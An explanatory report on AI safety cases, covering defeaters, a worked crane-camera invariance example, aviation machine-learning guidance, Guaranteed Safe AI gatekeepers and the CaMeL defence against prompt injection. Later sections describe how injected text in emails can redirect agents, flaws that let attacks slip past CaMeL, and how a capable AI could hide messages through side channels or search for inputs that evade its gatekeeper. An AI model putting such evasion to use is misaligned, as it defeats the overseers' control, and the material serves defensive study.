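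A team can respond to a sustained defeater by changing the system or narrowing the claim. If a small doubt remains, the team can treat it as a residual doubt, but someone has to assess its risk, including how severe and likely the harm is, and explicitly accept that risk. Assurance 2.0 doesn't prescribe a method for this assessment.

The people who built a system are poorly placed to find defeaters in its safety case, because they want the case to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that the team search first, then colleagues outside the team, then third parties. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A person involved said the reviewers found it partly because they lacked a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

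*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater. The form covers what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it arises, how the team has responded, and its current status, such as open, mitigated or residual. In one example, a drone combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that several sensors would be more reliable than one, but when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. This problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions.

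The card also shows why a reviewer should compare the response with the defeater. The drone's developers proposed keeping the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That deals with glare, but the card also lists radar clutter and partly hidden objects as causes. According to the card, the fix isn't available on every airframe and a risk of missed aircraft remains, so the status is correctly still "open".

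### A worked fragment for a swaying camera

Suppose a camera on a mast watches the ground under a crane. A detector draws boxes around people, and the crane stops when a box appears in the danger zone. The mast sways in the wind, so the engineers want to claim that a small camera movement does not change the detection.

The first step is to make the claim checkable:

If the scene shifts by up to two pixels in any direction at the network's input, including by fractions of a pixel, the detector reports the same people, and each box moves with the scene to within three pixels. This holds for at least 99.9 percent of frames in normal operation.

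Suppose also that the designers have a theorem that the network's score maps shift exactly with the picture, for any weights. The theorem requires that no layer aliases, the picture wraps around at the edges, the arithmetic is exact, the program correctly implements the formulas, and the whole picture shifts without changing in any other way. Several of these conditions are false for a real camera, so the fragment turns each condition into a sub-claim about the real system, with its own evidence.

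| Topic | Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Defeater: "unless ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliasing | The layers keep detections stable under whole and fractional shifts | The theorem, a check that every layer in the actual model meets its conditions, and shift tests on the trained weights in steps of an eighth of a pixel | a nonlinear layer creates fine detail that a later stride aliases, for example from a striped safety vest |
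| Borders | The edges of the frame don't hide people in the danger zone | A map of the detection score for a person at every position in the frame | padding lowers the scores in a band that crosses the danger zone |
| Precision | Rounding doesn't push a score across the detection threshold | The same recordings run in FP32 and in the deployed format, with a count of scores close to the threshold | the 8-bit version changes the scores of distant people by more than their margin |
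| Software | The installed program behaves like the one the team tested | A record of all versions and settings, and a repeat of the tests on the installed unit | an update changes the resizing step and with it the input size |
| Real motion | Swaying produces only the kinds of shift that the team tested | Measurements of the mast in strong wind, and pairs of frames from the real camera | gusts also tilt the camera or blur the picture |

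The fragment also needs a claim that these five sub-claims are enough. Assurance 2.0 calls this a side-claim, and it can have its own defeaters. For instance, none of the five covers the possibility that the camera compresses its video before sending it, and compression can affect a moving scene differently from a still one.

These invented test results illustrate how to evaluate the defeaters. In the precision test, no score changes by more than 0.002, and every score in the recordings is more than 0.002 from the threshold. This refutes the precision defeater for scenes like the recorded ones.

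However, the position map shows a band of low scores along the bottom of the frame, partly inside the danger zone. This sustains the border defeater, so the top claim is unsupported even though the theorem is true and the other tests went well. The team could retrain the network with different padding or re-aim the camera so that the danger zone is clear of the band, but it would have to make a new map in either case.

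The wind measurements show that the mast moves by more than two pixels only in gales. If site rules already forbid lifting in gales, and an automatic wind sensor enforces them, the team can reasonably accept this as a residual doubt. If enforcement depends on an operator noticing the weather, the doubt isn't small, because a person could be under a moving load just when the detector is least stable.

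### What one frame in a thousand means

The claim allows 0.1 percent of frames to fail. At 30 frames a second, that averages one failure every 33 seconds, or 108 an hour. A guarantee that protects 91 percent of pictures, like the one for crop selection, would leave 2.7 frames a second unprotected, although the detector would still get many of those right.

The danger of a 0.1 percent failure rate depends on whether the failures cluster. Suppose the crane can tolerate a missed person for at most half a second, or 15 frames. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so their failures aren't independent. If a person stands still at an unlucky position and the failures come in runs of 300 frames, the 0.1 percent rate produces a ten-second gap about every 2.8 hours. If each frame failed independently, the probability that a given run of 15 frames would all fail would be 0.001¹⁵, or 10⁻⁴⁵,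 so a dangerous gap would essentially never occur.

A swaying mast can also return the picture to the same bad offset on every swing. Software that tracks people between frames can bridge single missed frames, but a gap of several seconds would be longer than any reasonable bridging period.

The claim should therefore state a limit on how often dangerous gaps occur, and the evidence should come from continuous recordings instead of shuffled frames. The team would need about 3,000 representative hours without a dangerous gap to support a limit of one per 1,000 hours with 95 percent confidence. This follows from the same reasoning as the 3/n rule.

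### Confidence in the whole fragment

The 99.9 percent in the claim describes the detector, not how confident anyone should be that the claim is true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20, where the 95 percent measures how reliable the forecasting is rather than describing the weather.

They use two ways to combine confidence in the parts of an argument when all the parts have to be true. If part i has confidence cᵢ, then

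sum of doubts: total confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + ... + (1 − cₙ)]

product: total confidence = c₁ × c₂ × ... × cₙ

The first formula is a lower bound that holds however the doubts are related. The second holds only if they are independent, which is doubtful for the crane because a new compiler could affect both the rounding and the treatment of borders.

The crane fragment has six parts, counting the side-claim. If the team has 95 percent confidence in each, adding the doubts gives at least 70 percent confidence in the whole, and multiplying the confidences gives about 74 percent. To reach 95 percent overall, the team would need about 99.2 percent confidence in each part. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found a similar requirement for a fragment about cyberattacks, whose seven components needed about 99.3 percent each. They expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve when it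 depends on judgements about an uncertain future. A complete safety case has many more parts than either fragment.

It would be hard to justify 99.2 percent confidence that a set of tests covers every way a mast can move. The numbers are more useful for deciding which doubt to work on next. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by their effect on the top claim, how likely they are to be right and the effort needed to resolve them. For the crane, the border map would come early, since it takes little effort and a blind band would defeat the whole claim.

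Both formulas assume that the argument fails if any part fails, which is no longer true once there is a second, different kind of protection. If a radar sensor can also stop the crane, a person goes undetected only when both systems fail at once, so the safety argument no longer depends entirely on the camera fragment. The team would then have to show that the camera and radar don't share a weakness, an assumption that turned out to be false for the drone's sensors.

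### When to reject the fragment

A reviewer should reject the fragment in any of these cases:

- A condition of the theorem is false in service and no measurement covers the difference. "The network is alias-free by design" is no answer to a question about borders.
- A defeater is still open, or the evidence against it comes from a different version of the system.
- Dangerous gaps occur more often than the limit allows, even if fewer than 0.1 percent of frames fail.
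- A term changes its meaning between the claim and the evidence. If the claim counts pixels at the network's input but the team counted sensor pixels, and the software shrinks the picture in between, the tests covered too small a movement.
- The test scenes are easier than those in service, for instance because every person in them is large, centred and well lit.

Even a fragment that passes supports only the claim about movement, so the safety case needs a separate branch to show that the detector finds people.

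### How aviation separates the trained model from the running code

In the crane fragment, the software sub-claim carries the step from the network the team trained to the program on the installed unit. Aviation has a more developed procedure for this step. Conventional aviation software follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests at each level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, and the company Daedalean adapted it to machine learning in a joint project, and the result has the shape of a W:

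1. On the first downward stroke, engineers set the requirements for the machine-learning component, prepare the data and train the model.
2. On the first upward stroke, they verify the learning process and the model it produced.
3. On the second downward stroke, they implement the model, turning it into the program that will run on the aircraft or ground system.
4. On the last upward stroke, they verify this implemented version, called the inference model, integrate it and check it against the original requirements.

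EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* likewise has separate chapters on verifying the learning process, implementing the trained model, verifying the inference model, and configuration management.

Implementing a trained network can break an architectural guarantee even if nobody retrains it, for example by merging layers, storing weights in 8 bits or replacing the training library's kernels. Under the W-shaped process, the crane team would run the same pairs of shifted frames through the trained model and the implemented one. If the trained model passes and the implemented one fails, the conversion is at fault. Testing only the trained model would miss this failure. If the team tested only the implemented model, they would see the failure but wouldn't know whether the design, the weights or the conversion caused it.

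The same caution applies to engineers' tools. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By that reasoning, a team that lets an AI agent write its kernels has to verify each kernel thoroughly or qualify the agent. Checking the kernels is probably easier, but the usual tests aren't enough, because many AI-written kernels passed them and still violated batch invariance.

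### Where the aviation rules stand

Neither the detailed industry standard nor EASA's rules are final. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing the standard together, as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It will give guidelines for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE released a draft for public comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. Supporting information is due in mid-2027.

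On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules setting general requirements for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that public comments closed in March and that the proposal was awaiting EASA's responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but EASA had not done so by September.

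On June 3, 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. The EASA (2026) consultation ran until August 12. A team preparing a safety case now can use the W-shaped process as a sound engineering pattern but can't yet claim compliance with a finished standard.

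### What should trigger a new check

A safety case describes one configuration of a system, and any change to that configuration can reopen a defeater. The table lists the main triggers for the crane's detector.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Measured rates, score margins and certificates (the theorem survives if no layer has changed) | Shift tests, position map, precision test and any certificates |
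| Compiler or software library | Order of addition, resizing method, padding and merged layers | A comparison on stored frames, then the shift tests and position map if anything differs |
| Hardware | Rounding and the choice of kernels | The same comparison and tests on the new hardware |
| Precision | Score margins, and certificates that assume a number format | Precision test, shift tests and certificates |
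| Input size | Alignment of strides, effect of borders, and the size of a camera movement in network pixels | Layer check, position map and shift tests |
| Batching | Order of addition and, in some models, independence from other inputs | The same frames run alone and in every batch size in use |
| Camera, lens or mast | The range of real movement | Motion measurements and paired frames |

Many changes need only a quick first check. The team can save the detector's exact outputs on a set of frames, rerun the detector on those frames after an update, and compare the outputs bit by bit. Identical outputs are good evidence that the old results still apply, although frames outside the set could behave differently. If the outputs differ, the team should compare the differences with the score margins and repeat the affected tests. This check doesn't work after retraining, because new weights change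 the outputs anyway.

All this assumes that the team knows when something has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the owner can't freeze the configuration that the safety case describes. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers of the most advanced models don't currently give customers a safety case for the model to build into their own. The owner should use a fixed model version if the provider offers one, or else can run the stored inputs on a schedule and treat any unexplained difference as a trigger. The scheduled runs detect a change only after it has reached users, so the safety case must also show that the system is safe enough in the meantime.

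Defeater cards have a place for such triggers. If the card about borders lists input size and padding as triggers, an engineer who changes either one can see that they need to reopen the card, even if the person who wrote it has left the company.

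## Judge broader claims that an AI system is safe by design

The guarantee in the crane's safety case covers one narrow property of one detector. Some researchers want a system's structure to guarantee that even a very capable AI cannot cause harm, whatever its weights have learned. One such proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would let an AI act only after the action has been proven safe. Another, CaMeL, is a working design that prevents strangers from taking control of an AI agent through text it reads.

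### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- The **world model** predicts what would happen in the world as a result of the AI's output. It has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overestimate the range of possible effects where it is uncertain.
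- The **safety specification** defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose the liquid in a tank must stay below 50 degrees. It is now between 38 and 40 degrees, and the heater warms it by 1 to 3 degrees a minute. If an AI proposes three minutes of heating, the liquid can reach at most 40 + 3 × 3 = 49 degrees, so the verifier approves the proposal.

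The AI can remain a black box, because the proof concerns the action it proposes. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, describes a "gatekeeper" that accepts an action only if it comes with a valid proof. Checking the proof takes little computation, even though finding it may be hard. Like an architectural guarantee, this protection doesn't depend on the AI's weights.

The specification is easy to write for some tasks and very hard for others. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must avoid collisions, but a formal version of "never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

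### What a proof about the world depends on

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers an essay in which Andrew Dickson argues that such proofs concern only a simplified representation of the world. They apply to a physical system only if the model is correct and the data about the system's starting state are good, and nobody can prove either. If a valve sticks and the tank warms by 4 degrees a minute, it can reach 52 degrees even though the proof contains no mistake, because the proof's premise is false.

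Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes between the property that should always hold, the specification, the implementation and reality. An error can enter between any two of these levels. Hatfield-Dodds argues that Guaranteed Safe AI has only "moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world and that the verifier is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong.

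The talk also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs are irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. The second claim is too strong. At the usual distances, Murray found false certificates only for networks with manipulated weights, not for ordinary FP32 networks.

### Proofs about software and proofs about the world

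Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model needs to be sound rather than exact. The tank calculation works without the exact temperature or heating rate, as long as the true values lie within the stated ranges. This answers the demand for complete data but not the whole objection, because the claim that the heater never exceeds 3 degrees a minute still depends on measurement and engineering judgement.

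Dalrymple and colleagues show how model error can accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 90 percent after 1,000 steps and 37 percent after 10,000. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world.

Ammann therefore proposes short-term guarantees and a backup controller. Before each action by the advanced AI, the verifier checks only that the backup, a simpler and trusted controller, could still return the system to safety. A monitor also compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to the backup if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. But the guarantee has conditions, and a monitor can check some of them while the system runs, provided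 it detects a problem like the stuck valve before the tank overheats.

Ammann agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that language models are so large that verifying their weights is intractable, but says the programme doesn't try to. It avoids the problem by checking proposed actions instead.

The reply also distinguishes proofs about software from proofs about physical systems. A program's code is fully available, and the rules of its language define what each instruction does. In HACMS, an earlier US defence programme, verified software such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter that carried people. Ammann argues that securing critical software this way would be valuable even if proofs about the physical world remain out of reach.

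This distinction matters in a dispute about DNA synthesis machines. Hatfield-Dodds thought an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Omohundro required a proof that each DNA sequence is harmless to people, which would take biological knowledge that nobody has. Omohundro replied that the proof would only have to show that the machine cannot make sequences missing from an approved list. That is mostly a claim about software and locks, and it is much easier to prove. But a biosafety board would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the proof would not show that the board was right.

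Ammann thinks the approach suits well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. A fair test of any "safe by design" claim is therefore whether the domain where the proof works includes the danger that motivated it.

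### Where the practical work stands

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

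ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would no longer fund a dedicated team to train AI for this workflow. General models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall.

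In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan for the programme, Ammann (2026) now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely". Some work on physical systems continues. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is testing solutions with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists several theory projects as active and others as closed, with funding still open for cybersecurity. These accounts describe tools, models and planned demonstrations, but no capable AI that already controls a physical system under the kind of guarantee proposed in 2024.

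The change of course supports part of each side's case. AI is making proofs easier to produce, as the programme's supporters expected. But Ammann also notes in the 2026 plan that, as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which are the parts Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubted most.

### CaMeL's narrower guarantee

AI agents read emails, files and web pages while they work, and any of these can contain text intended to take control of the agent. The hidden text in Trail of Bits' rescaled pictures is one example of this attack, called indirect prompt injection. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't rely on the model to resist such text. It divides the work, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe:

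1. A privileged language model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a program that serves as the plan. It doesn't see the data that the tools return.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information from an email or web page, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
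4. Before each tool call, a security policy uses these labels to allow or block the call.

Suppose a user asks the system to summarize meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to someone else as well, the system won't follow it, because the plan has no such step. The hidden text could still make the summary false. If the plan takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker could also change the address, and then only a policy could block the message.

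Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls must follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but can't add new branches.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, identify gaps in CaMeL's protection. CaMeL assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy, and it doesn't address side channels, which reveal information indirectly. For example, if a program reads a secret number and visits a web page that many times, the page's owner can learn the number by counting visits. They add that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so a summary could pass a malicious instruction on to a person who then follows it.

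The protection also makes agents less capable. Tallam and Miller cite a 67 percent completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on 112 industrial tasks in 2026. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival defence, also found CaMeL much slower than lightweight filters and prompts.

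### Later tests of CaMeL

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a team of agents. CaMeL treats an agent's instructions as trusted, but when another agent writes those instructions, they may include material from an untrusted source. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data. Unlike equivariant layers, protected agents can lose their guarantee when combined, because one agent's output may violate an assumption behind the next agent's guarantee.

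Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached when a value passes between agents. On the industrial tasks, it lowered average success by another 3.2 points.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran 949 attack cases on each model in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, 12.9 percent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the new protocol. However, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. They warn that this may reflect the particular attacks tested, since a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model it included. Of the two results with no successful attacks, only the protocol's comes with a reason to expect protection against untested attacks.

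That reason depends on the interpreter working correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report two flaws in CaMeL that Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) identified in *The LLMbda Calculus*. First, CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency. Suppose a program sets x to "no", then changes it to "yes" if a stranger's email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the program skips the change and x can keep its trusted label, although its value depends on the email. A policy that relies on the label might then allow a call that it should block. Second, when CaMeL retries after a failure, the pattern of failures can leak information. The multi-agent version doesn't retry, but it inherits the first flaw.

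### The same questions for both proposals

| Question | Guaranteed Safe AI | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Is the property exactly stated? | Only after someone chooses a specification and a world model for a particular use | Yes: untrusted data cannot add steps to an agent's plan |
| Does the running system satisfy it? | Proof can cover the software, but the physical part also needs measured limits and working hardware | The separation protects a single agent's plan, but missed dependencies can weaken the policies, and teams need the extra protocol |
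| Does it rule out the harm? | Only harm that the specification covers and the world model can predict | It blocks added actions, but not false summaries, malicious users or side channels |

Side channels are a problem for both. A capable AI might hide a message in its choice among several solutions that all pass the verifier. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter on the reply pointed out that the time the AI takes to answer could convey more.

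### How far the failed invariances count as evidence

The failed invariances are good evidence that a running program may lack a property its design was meant to guarantee. Engineers believed for decades that their networks ignored position, and accuracy tests did not expose the error. CaMeL carries a similar risk because its safety argument is sound, but the interpreter's code may not meet the argument's conditions. Gatekeepers also risk the same failure as the faulty certifiers, and a checker that accepts invalid proofs offers no protection, however good the specification is.

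The analogy is weaker in other respects. Many of the failed invariances were assumptions that nobody had proved for the actual network, whereas Guaranteed Safe AI would require a proof and an explicit list of assumptions. For a gatekeeper's own code, verified software such as seL4 is a closer comparison, and its record is more encouraging. Rounding does not affect CaMeL's labels, which are not computed with approximate arithmetic, but it does matter when a world model or a neural controller uses floating-point numbers. The published failures also do not give a failure rate, because researchers probably write up broken guarantees more often than intact ones.

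The record may understate the danger in one respect. A swaying mast produces the pixel offset that hides a person only by chance, but an attacker searches for an input that gets past a defence, and a capable AI might search for one that gets past its gatekeeper.
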